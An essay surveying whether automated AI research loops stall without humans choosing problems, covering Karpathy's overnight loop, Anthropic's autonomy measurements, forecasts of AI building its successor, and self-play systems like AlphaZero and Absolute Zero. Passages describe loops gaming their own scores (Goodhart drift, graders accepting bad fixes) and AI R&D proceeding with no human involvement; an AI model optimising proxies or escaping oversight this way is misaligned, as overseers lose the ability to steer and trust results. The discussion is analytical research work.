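# Whether automated research loops stall when humans do not choose the problems

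## What a research loop is and who chooses its problems

An automated research loop is a computer system that repeatedly proposes research, carries it out, evaluates the result and uses that evaluation to decide what to do next. Such loops now tune the training of language models, search for proofs and write papers. People still choose most of the problems. No one yet knows whether the loops would keep producing worthwhile results if people stopped choosing, and the answer affects how fast AI research could move without people.

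The idea is older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s whose designers set it to work on yeast genes. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, picked experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis, then repeated the cycle. King counts Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles.

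The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a much smaller loop, in which an AI agent (a language model able to edit files and run commands) gets the code for training a small language model and runs unsupervised overnight. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the program, describes one turn of the loop. The agent edits the training file, for example to change the network's shape or the batch size, and runs the altered code for exactly five minutes. It then computes validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the newly trained model predicts text held back from training, where lower is better. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old file. This allows about twelve experiments an hour and about a hundred in a night.

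A person can intervene at any stage of the loop. Before it starts, someone picks the training code, the five-minute limit and the score. During a turn, someone could suggest the edit, or overrule the keep-or-discard rule because an idea deserves a longer trial. In the morning, someone reads through the hundred experiments and decides which are worth reporting. In Karpathy's design, the agent works alone overnight toward a goal that a person has already set.

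### Levels of choice

Research problems are chosen at three levels. The broadest is the area, such as language-model training, wetland ecology, or number theory. The second is a specific question within that area, such as how low the score can go in five minutes of training. The narrowest is the next experiment, such as trying a particular batch size. Karpathy's program leaves only the next experiment to the system. Because a system can have complete freedom to choose experiments but none to choose the area, the word "autonomous" means little unless the level is specified.

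A fourth decision is which results to show. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates setting the area, forming the question and selecting the outputs, and notes that in the best-known demonstrations people kept control of both the area and the outputs. The AI Scientist, a system that takes machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript, worked inside a subfield that its user specified. Its successor's developers "selected the most promising complete output" for submission to a conference workshop. Selecting outputs can hide bad problem choice, even though it is not strictly problem choice itself. If only one in twenty of a loop's papers is worth reading, and a person reads them all and publishes only that one, outsiders see a perfect record. This is why Fujimura reports every run of an agent that wrote its own questions.

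*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers similar ground by describing an employee's career. New staff carry out tasks specified by someone else, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, such as what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic places Claude at the middle stage. People supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

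The rungs do not correspond exactly to the levels. Someone on the middle rung chooses the experiments and probably some of the narrower questions, while someone on the top rung chooses the area. In one of Anthropic's own projects, for example, the company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, shared findings and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

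Other classifications draw the line in much the same place. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, grades autonomy in AI development from L1 to L5, and only at L5 does the system form its own objectives. Its developers graded their own workflow task by task, placing experimentation and deployment at L4 and the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at L2. The scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, has no level for self-chosen objectives. At its highest level the agent works for hours or days, but the researcher supplies an idea or at least a well-posed question, along with goals, metrics and a list of approaches already tried. The guide warns that the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan is thin.

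Some of the most specific public figures on frontier companies come from Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and works fully autonomously in no part that the company measured. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task while people supervise, correct and approve, so even this work starts with a high-level request from a person. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, conclude that people still set the higher-level directions and that companies have handed over decision-making least. They also note that an average can conceal a single line of research in which AI leads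 every task. A loop could therefore close in one part of a company well before the average showed it.

### Flattening, narrowing and drift

A research loop can run every night and still have stalled. Stalling here means any of three failures, and each needs its own measurement because one can be severe when the other two are absent.

Flattening means that results stop improving. It is the easiest failure to see where a score exists, because a plot of the best score so far against the number of experiments, or the computing used, shows where the curve levels off. In a loop like Karpathy's, the agent discards every change that worsens the score, so the best score can never get worse and the warning sign is a growing wait between accepted changes.

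When a loop's results level off, the system may have run out of ideas, or the problem may have no improvements left to find. Anthropic runs a test in which Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code that trains a small model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold with a model of May 2025 to about 52-fold with one of April 2026, but the company cautions that the size of the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A fair test of flattening therefore compares the loop with a skilled person or a different system. If either still finds improvements where the loop finds none, the limit lies in the loop.

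Narrowing means that the loop keeps repeating the same kind of idea. It can happen even while the score rises, because a hundred small adjustments to the learning rate may each help a little while the agent never tries a different architecture. Detecting it therefore requires measuring the variety of the proposals, including the failed ones. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, list several computable measures of novelty that could be used for this. One is the number of bits needed to encode a new item under a model of what is already known. Another is the distance between the new item and known ones, either in a graph of linked concepts or in a neural network's internal representation. One could compare each new proposal with the loop's earlier ones in this way and check whether the typical distance shrinks over time.

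Running the same loop several times and comparing the results is a cruder check, but probably a good one. Fujimura's agent listed the same satellite data product in all five of its runs, though no run had access to the others. Neither check is enough alone. Krenn and Champion concede that such measures capture only a small part of scientific novelty, and a proposal can differ greatly from all the others because it is nonsense.

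Drift is the hardest to catch. Output continues, and it may look varied and score well, but it has little value. The loop's own measurements may not reveal this, since its judge may be the part that has gone wrong. The general problem is called Goodhart's law. A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, because a system optimising for it can exploit the gap between the measure and what people wanted. Detecting drift takes outside judgement. One could give experts a random sample of the loop's results, unlabelled and mixed with comparable human work, or wait to see whether anyone builds on the results. If the loop is drifting, its internal score rises while the outside rating stays flat. These checks are slow and expensive, which is presumably why people often count output instead, but a count does not show whether the output is valuable. The typical Anthropic engineer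 merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company itself says that figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Krenn and Champion worry about systematic blind spots, regions of science that a system leaves unexplored because of hidden biases in its design or objective. This is a further failure, somewhere between narrowing and drift. Sampling the loop's output can't expose a blind spot, because the loop produces nothing in that region. Finding one would require comparing the loop's work with an independent list of problems the field considers open.

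### Correctness and importance

Many of the strongest loops depend on a verifier, an automatic check that a result is right. The clearest example is a proof checker, which takes a formal statement and a proposed proof as inputs and checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. It accepts a proof that 1,000,003 plus 2 equals 1,000,005 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture, because the check does not depend on what else would follow from the theorem, who would use it, or what the same effort might have achieved elsewhere. Test scores have a similar limit. Karpathy's score can show that a small model predicts text better after five minutes of training, but not whether the same trick works in a large model or whether the improvement matters.

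When a verified result does matter, it is usually because the problem was already important. Krenn and Champion describe more than a dozen AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors that are, in theory, more sensitive than the designs hundreds of researchers had produced over two or three decades. Software can confirm the sensitivity, but after half a year of analysis the physicists still could not see the idea behind the designs. They knew the result mattered because their field had long wanted more sensitive detectors.

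Could a machine score importance directly? There are stand-ins. Programmers can reward an agent for taking actions whose consequences it predicts badly, a simple form of curiosity, and agents trained this way learn to play many computer games without ever using the games' own scores. Surprise has formulas too. Shannon's surprisal of an observation *x* is −log P(*x*), so it is high whenever *x* was unlikely. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves one's beliefs about the hypotheses *h*:

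Σ P(*h* | *x*) log [P(*h* | *x*) / P(*h*)], summed over all *h*.

An observation can have large surprisal but zero Bayesian surprise. Any particular sequence of a thousand fair coin tosses is extremely improbable, but it teaches nothing to someone already certain that the coin is fair. A research loop that sought high surprisal could therefore accumulate a large amount of noise.

Bayesian surprise has had one practical success, IBM's recipe generator Chef Watson. It searched for dishes that combined high Bayesian surprise with high predicted pleasantness, and human chefs rated many of the results as both new and good. This worked because IBM had large collections of recipes and of people's ratings of flavours. Science has no equally convenient data. In the SciMuse project, more than a hundred research-group leaders of Germany's Max Planck Society rated ideas that an AI system had generated.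 Krenn and Champion report that even with more than 4,000 ratings, they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

This is far from showing that no formula exists, and a model might predict such ratings without anyone being able to explain them. King lists identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" as one of the remaining human advantages, but offers this as a judgement, not a measurement.

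### The problem backlog

A loop does not need to find important problems while there are plenty in the problem backlog, the unsolved problems that people have already posed. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that govern the flow of fluids, was for years one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues recount that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution. Because mathematicians had decided long before that the problem mattered, and a verifier could check the answer, a success like this is very strong evidence about a loop's ability to solve problems but almost no evidence about its ability to choose them.

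If a backlog holds *B* problems, and each year loops solve *s* of them and people add *p* new ones, it runs out after *B*/(*s* − *p*) years, or never if *p* is at least as large as *s*. With 1,000 problems, 300 solved and 100 added each year, it lasts five years. The formula treats all problems as alike, but loops will tend to take the problems within reach and those with a clear test of success. The remaining problems will then be harder and vaguer, so results could flatten well before the backlog is empty.

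Someone also has to choose which ideas on a long list to work on. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue.

### Why forecasters care

Many experts expect that fully automating AI research would speed up AI progress enormously, so they want to know how near it is. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observes that forecasters mostly extrapolate what is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task an AI can complete, a habit known as the streetlight effect. To correct for this, Epoch AI breaks the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning, an online technology reference, lists as Decide,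 Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Problem choice belongs mostly under Decide, and it is hard to benchmark because a grader would have to know which problems were worth studying.

Choosing problems is easy to overlook because it takes little time. Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers in 2024 and concluded that forming hypotheses and planning are vital to the work but seem to take up a relatively small part of a project. The share of research hours automated could therefore approach 100% while humans still made every important choice.

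Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to research organisations, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, so even that small remainder of human work limits the overall pace. If people's share of the original working time is *h*, and machines do everything else *k* times faster, the total speed-up is 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*). With *h* at 5% and *k* at 100, the speed-up is about 17, and no value of *k* can raise it above 20. Letting the machine make the choices removes that limit in theory, but the formula measures only time and assumes that the machine's choices are as good as the ones they replace. A loop that uses its computing on the wrong questions can lose more than it gained by not waiting for a person.

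## Three views on whether humans must choose

Researchers disagree about whether an automated research loop would choose the wrong questions on its own, and about how much it matters who chooses. Some expect loops to stall unless people pick the problems. Others think choosing problems is another skill that models will learn. A third group expects people to keep choosing without slowing the loop much, because most progress is incremental and setting the direction is a small share of the work.

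These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different things. One is about what a loop would do without people, another is about how long loops will need people, and the third is about how much of a burden it is to keep them. Someone could consistently think that today's loops would stall if left alone, that models will learn to choose problems within a few years, and that people can choose them until then without much burden. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues both that models may learn to choose and that progress will speed up even if they never do.

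### Importance as a human judgement

Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that a problem's importance must come from human needs and priorities, since most species assign no value to scientific discoveries. Tan therefore treats science as a problem of allocating resources. Funders choose among proposals, scientists among hypotheses and readers among papers, all with limited time and money. Better machines do not remove this shortage and may worsen it. If AI systems wrote millions of papers, scientists might never notice the few real breakthroughs among them, and laboratories would face far more hypotheses than they could test. Someone would also have to keep judging, as results come in, which directions to continue and which to drop.

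Tan accepts that AI may become effective at some of these choices, but objects that nobody can hold an AI accountable for them. King explains that an AI system cannot lose a professional licence, go to prison or compensate the people it harms. But accountability requires only that some person answer for a choice, so a laboratory director could take responsibility for an agenda that a machine drew up. King worries that such approval becomes a formality unless the person giving it has the information, time, authority and competence to step in.

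The values argument is clearest in mathematics, because most theorems have no practical use by which to judge their worth. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) responds to recent AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, and of other conjectures of similar stature. Braverman argues that for decades mathematicians could avoid questions of value, because a lemma mattered if it helped towards an established goal or got past a well-known obstacle. Once machines clear such obstacles on demand, mathematicians can no longer use difficulty to judge what is worth doing and have to decide that openly.

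Braverman argues that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", however good its questions become, because people are the reference point for importance. The argument does not depend on any weakness in the machines, and Braverman is happy for mathematicians to use AI to explore and evaluate questions. Braverman compares mathematicians to gold appraisers. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. Mathematicians who value a proof less once proofs become easy to produce are doing the same job. Braverman adds that a community can be a credible reference point only while many of its members still do mathematics.

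Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reach a similar conclusion even though they assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that it understands human values perfectly. They argue that people should still direct research because a community's priorities get their authority from the deliberation that produces them. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote. They would let machines propose agendas and make many routine choices, provided that people set the standards, adopt proposals for reasons they can state and keep real authority to reject them.

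None of this shows that a loop would stall. If an AI can predict what a community would choose after deliberating, a loop that follows its predictions will work on problems the community wants solved. Heidari and Mohseni could still object that nobody had authorised the work, but that objection concerns legitimacy and applies equally to a loop with excellent results. Braverman likewise makes a claim about who has the standing to assign value, not a prediction about whether loops will stall.

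People might also not care about results that nobody asked for. This would be an unusual kind of drift, because it could end without any change to the loop if people became interested. Some people would already be interested. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to enlarge public mathematical knowledge whether people, AI or both together make the discoveries. He might see progress in machine-made theorems that might matter little to a mathematician who cares mainly about the craft of proving.

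An argument from values to a stall needs a further premise, and the best candidate is that values change in response to results. Braverman's gold example depends on this, and Heidari and Mohseni hold that communities form their values partly by deliberating. A loop that lost contact with people today would keep serving today's tastes, so its output would slowly lose value even if it had started with perfect information about those tastes. This seems right, but it shows only that the loop needs fresh information about what people value, which it could get from surveys or from seeing which results people use. It does not establish the sceptics' conclusion that people must choose the problems.

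A loop in which humans do not choose the problems would still reflect human values, because its designers' technical choices persist after they stop working on it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that designers build values into a system through such choices, for instance when they favour predictive power or low resource use.

The values argument also has less force in AI research than in pure mathematics. A method that trains an equally good model at half the cost is useful to the loop regardless of anyone's taste. Even in mathematics, the danger may instead come from badly designed institutions. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, worries that such institutions could cause human understanding, and possibly mathematical progress itself, to stall even with AI systems far better than people at mathematics. But Litt also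 expects producing interesting mathematics to depend less and less on human understanding.

### The pull of the measurable

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a different argument that does predict a stall. It rests on the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest, presumes that the rest is unimportant and finally denies that it exists. Machine-learning methods need a number to optimise, and often a lot of data in a convenient format, so projects that use them lean towards questions where both are available. A research loop would therefore narrow, returning to the same well-measured problems, or drift, as its score stopped reflecting what people need.

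The running example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that carry ions through a battery without any liquid. The AI system MatterGen can generate candidate materials to fit whatever property a user specifies, such as high conductivity. But the main obstacle to a working battery might be instability where two materials meet, or the difficulty of manufacturing at scale, and MatterGen does not identify which. Someone who knows the field has to decide what the main obstacle is before running the system.

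Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes a similar division of labour in a published conversation, Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). DeepMind looks for problems with an enormous space of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Among the many that qualify, it looks for "root nodes", problems whose solution opens new branches of research, as protein structure prediction did. A machine could probably check for data and a clear objective, but recognising a root node requires estimating what other scientists would do with the answer.

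*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the worry to loops that select their own problems. Automated selection may favour problems that are cheap to study, easily measured or likely to give positive results, and neglect slow or uncertain ones. Automation reduces the work of producing a paper but not the work of deciding whether its question matters.

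However, the evidence that Bisht and colleagues cite for narrowing comes from human scientists, who chose their own problems. In an analysis of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics under study by 4.63%. If people with AI tools crowd towards topics with plentiful data, that is a weak reason to leave the choice to people. Researchers can also do this without AI tools. *The Field of AI Alignment* claims that human researchers in AI safety show the same streetlight effect, and that the field rewards work on easy problems over work on plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

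The argument therefore needs to compare a loop with a scientific community facing the same incentives. The loop might well be worse, because it has no mechanism for keeping work that lowers its one fixed score, while a community usually contains a few stubborn people who ignore the fashion. Whether this difference matters depends on how varied the machine's ideas are to begin with.

### What training leaves out

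Bisht and colleagues attribute a further weakness of models to their training data. Published papers omit much of a laboratory's tacit knowledge, such as which reagents behave differently between suppliers or which impressive conductivity measurements are artifacts of the sample's shape. They also omit most failures, so a model trained on every paper can still confidently propose a family of materials that several groups have already tried and abandoned. To show how much failure data can help, Bisht and colleagues cite a machine-learning model that beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds after its training included unpublished failed syntheses.

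Consensus also causes problems. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which established theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have rejected the result because it disagreed with the training data. That may be true, but most human experts rejected it too. The example shows the value of one person who refuses to drop an anomaly, and it is unclear whether any agent in an automated loop would do the same.

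The later stages of training may make this less likely. In preference optimisation, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like what is familiar. To see whether models converge, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 of them, from four developers, the full text of 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Each model gave ten answers per paper. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. For the materials papers, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different developers' models were nearly as close, at 0.64.

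They also computed a Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model scored about 2.9, while ten from ten different models scored only 3.6. For the biology papers, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1. Adding more models to a loop would therefore add little variety, at least when all of them start from the same paper.

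These numbers have no human baseline, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also produce only three or four distinct ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models generate hypotheses from puzzles in researchers' own preprints and compared them with the hypotheses people had proposed. Models without extended reasoning converged on similar hypotheses, but reasoning models produced hypotheses as diverse as those from people. However, every model proposed far fewer null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, than people did. The two experiments used different tasks, so their results do not flatly contradict each other, but Bao and colleagues' result makes it hard to treat lack of variety as a fixed property of language models.

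Bisht and colleagues do not claim that AI scientists are impossible, and they exempt mathematics from most of their case. Their objections are stronger where mistakes are slower and harder to detect. A proof assistant rejects a bad proof within seconds. Calculating a material's stability takes hours and gives only a proxy, while trying to make the material can take months and produce a result that needs interpreting. In much of AI research, mistakes show up fairly quickly, at least with small models. Karpathy's overnight loop evaluates a change every five minutes and can record every change that failed, so it generates the failure data that published papers leave out.

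Their remedies also point towards letting machines choose problems. They propose a public registry of AI-generated hypotheses, including the failed ones, and training on open reviews of papers and research proposals so that models learn scientific judgement. But they insist that scale alone will not be enough, because a larger model trained the same way would converge on the same ideas. If they are right, models trained with today's methods choose problems poorly, though it is unclear whether better methods would fix this.

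### A loop with no outside signal

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nothing gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that this supply comes only from slow contact with the real world. Models can practise programming because programmers have left a vast public record of the work itself. For most other jobs, the record consists of description and advice. Reed compares learning from this kind of record to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

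If a company shut its automated researchers in a data centre to improve its models, they would have only the company's own tests to work against. Scores would rise and the company would seem to be approaching superintelligence, but the new abilities would not carry over to the outside world. Reed illustrates this with a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Reed thinks better simulations would not solve the problem, because some of the missing information does not exist until customers or voters react to something new.

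This is a better argument for drift than the argument from values, because it gives a mechanism. But the remedy it implies is contact with the world, which is different from having humans choose the problems. A loop that sold a product, read the complaints and picked its next problem from them would meet much of Reed's condition with nobody setting its agenda. Reed's conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. Reed disputes that automating AI research would quickly bring superintelligence in every domain, but leaves room for rapid progress in coding and AI research.

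In reply, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a plan in which AI first becomes superintelligent at AI research alone, then invents a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Gathering those examples might take a few months, so a shortage of data would slow the process without stopping it. Reed doubts that AI could invent such an algorithm, because automated researchers could hardly tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Old problems might be enough for that comparison, at least at first, but neither side has shown whether they are.

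### Taste as one more skill

Hassabis agrees with the sceptics about today's systems. He says that asking the right question "is the hardest part of science" and that these systems lack the creativity to come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He suggests training a system on nothing later than 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. For now, he says, the answer is "clearly no". But he thinks machines could gain this ability. He describes intuition as knowledge that the brain acquires through experience and cannot consciously access or explain, and says that an AI system could in the limit model it.

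Research taste looks more like an ordinary skill once someone breaks it into parts. *You can't skip exploration* divides it into coming up with promising experiments more often and telling better proposals from worse ones more accurately. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) lists criteria scientists use to decide which ideas to pursue: whether an idea is plausible and interesting, whether it fits the evidence, and whether it would unify or explain anything. Scientists often apply these criteria without stating them, but a system that learns from examples may still learn them, since language models have picked up many rules that nobody wrote out for them.

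Anthropic argues that models might acquire research taste as they acquired other abilities. Models once couldn't explain why a joke is funny, reason about what other people believe or solve linguistic riddles, and they later became good at all three. Anthropic also offers early measurements suggesting that Claude is getting better at proposing the next step in a research session.

The comparison with jokes leaves out a difference in feedback. Almost anyone can say at once whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, so developers can collect any number of judgments. Feedback on individual experiments can be nearly as quick, and a loop that runs twelve experiments an hour gets about 105,000 results in a year. A choice of research area may take years to produce useful results, and even then people argue about whether another area would have produced better ones. A model trained on quick feedback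 could therefore become excellent at choosing batch sizes while learning very little about which area to study.

One could get more examples of the larger choices from history, or train a model on experts' opinions of new ideas. Bao and colleagues did the latter, and their small model predicted scientists' preferences better than leading general-purpose models did. However, the scientists in their study favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. A model that learned those preferences faithfully would favour the same hypotheses, so it could match expert taste without finding the questions that turn out to matter. *You can't skip exploration* argues that even the best reasoner in the world would have to run experiments to find out things that nobody yet knows.

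Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgement to choose problems. In one of its three scenarios, more computing and data do not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress needs a new idea. The company thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. But the disagreement is largely about a capability that is hard to measure, so those curves may be weak evidence about it.

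### A small share of the work

Anthropic argues that AI development would accelerate even if models never acquired good taste. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer (the network design behind current language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again, and AI systems are now very good at this kind of work. Setting direction makes up less than 10% of the work. If people spend most of their time setting direction and Claude handles the rest, each person steers much more research than before.

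After months of tuning a training setup by hand, Karpathy let the agent run for one night, and it found adjustments he had missed. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he then advised researchers to take themselves out of the loop where objective metrics exist, though people would still choose the metric.

Some researchers think that people speed up research as well as direct it. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues for building AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. It claims that collaboration would solve the open problems of AI sooner and let people steer the work towards good outcomes. If so, removing people from the choice of problems would slow research down.

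Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He means a system that could plausibly build its successor autonomously. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate of 30% by 2027. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark describes a system that someone could tell to make a better version of itself and that would then do so on its own.

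Clark argues that AI may need little creativity to automate its own development. Unlike the claim that people can choose problems with little effort, this argument can support a forecast of research without people. Clark does not think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but most advances in the field come from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, and an AI can also decide which parameters to vary. Relatively uncreative systems could therefore improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new insights. The premise that most research is incremental can thus support either the view that people can make the few important choices with little effort or the view that a machine's mediocre choices are good enough. Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, which makes the same argument in similar terms, so the two do not count as independent support.

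Some of Clark's evidence from May is now dated. Clark mentioned a project that set an AI system on about 700 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians running the project found only one of them interesting. By December, Braverman was writing about AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. That is an enormous advance in solving problems, but humans had posed the hypothesis, as they had the Erdős problems.

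A weak point in the incremental argument is that rare ideas can still account for much of the long-run progress. Suppose a new architecture allows incremental improvements that would take people five years, and machines make them in six months. If people still need five years to think of the next architecture, the loop stalls until they do. Anthropic can reply that faster experiments would also bring new ideas sooner, which is plausible but does not follow from the speed of the incremental work.

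Faster execution can also give people more choices to make. Anthropic has found that as Claude writes more code, human code review has become a bottleneck. A task that was once a small share of the work can become a larger one when the rest speeds up. People could keep pace by approving machine choices in bulk, but then King's concern about nominal approval would apply again, and it would be hard to say that people were still choosing.

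Other critics doubt that incremental work will produce the results Anthropic and Clark expect. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, accept that agents will speed up narrow, verifiable tasks such as making existing systems more efficient, but do not expect this to produce broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Their doubt rests partly on a small test in which agents worked on open research questions and reviewers rejected both resulting papers. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

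### Where the views part

Five cruxes separate the views, and researchers can test most of them.

Reed's argument depends on whether a system can keep learning useful things from self-play, which means playing games against itself or solving problems it writes for itself. If it can, the outside world is not the only source of problems, at least in the domain where it keeps learning. If the tasks become repetitive or the gains level off early, a research loop will need problems from elsewhere. The hardest part is checking that skill on self-set tasks carries over to tasks set by someone else.

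A score from outside the loop may help, but how much depends on whether it also prevents narrowing. A fixed test stops a system from rewarding itself for nonsense, but the score can rise while the ideas narrow. After letting agents do research on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, Anthropic's alignment researchers concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. If they are right, humans will still direct the research by choosing the score, even when agents take over the experiments.

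Much of the argument about values depends on whether machines pose questions that others value. Hassabis would want to see a machine produce a conjecture that mathematicians find deeply meaningful, or a game as elegant as Go. It would be a good sign if people chose to work on machine-posed questions when no company had paid them to or claimed in a press release that the questions mattered. Braverman could accept this and still say that the mathematicians gave the questions their value by taking them up. Their interest would still show that a loop can find worthwhile problems without a person choosing them beforehand.

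A system might generate one excellent question among thousands of poor ones and be unable to tell which it was, so learning taste is a separate problem from generating good questions. To learn taste, models would have to predict how research turns out, not merely which proposals experts like, and do so for questions and research areas as well as for the next experiment. If they could predict well for experiments but not for areas, that would favour having people choose the area and machines do the rest.

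Finally, it is unclear how much the need for human choices would limit the pace of research. Loops that stall without people might still move very fast with them, if a few good decisions a month can keep thousands of agents doing useful work. Or each advance might raise so many new choices that people become the main constraint. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether self-improving AI requires open-ended research at all. If it does not, a system with poor judgment about which problems to pursue could still improve itself considerably.

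## Self-play: learning from tasks a system sets itself

Board games provide the best evidence that a system can keep improving on problems nobody gave it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned by playing against itself. Nobody showed it human games or picked positions for it to study. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in each game within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each.

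The rules of a game provide much of what people provide in research. They define winning, so AlphaZero always had a goal, and they determine who has won, so it had a perfect verifier. Playing against itself gave it an equally strong opponent that improved whenever it did. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that a player can stay hard to beat only by getting better. Someone writing questions has easier ways to cause mistakes, such as making the questions ambiguous.

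People chose which games AlphaZero learned, though, and the program generated its own practice material within each one. Its design worked for three games, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Reed's claim that a loop needs outside problems is about systems that don't have a game's rules to work within. The closest experiments to that case have language models write their own exercises.

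### Proposers and solvers

In these experiments, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Both roles are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The results depend on how the system checks the answers and what it rewards the proposer for.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Python as the verifier. Each task has a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which is missing. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

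For the first two kinds of task, a language model reads a few of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, then writes a program and an input. Python runs the program twice, and the system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise Python's output becomes the correct answer. The same model then tries to solve the task, Python checks its attempts, and training updates the model as both proposer and solver. For the third kind, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a short description. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and say that the model could have started without it.

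The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it receives nothing if *s* is exactly 0 or 1. A task that the solver always fails or always gets right provides no contrast between good and bad attempts to learn from.

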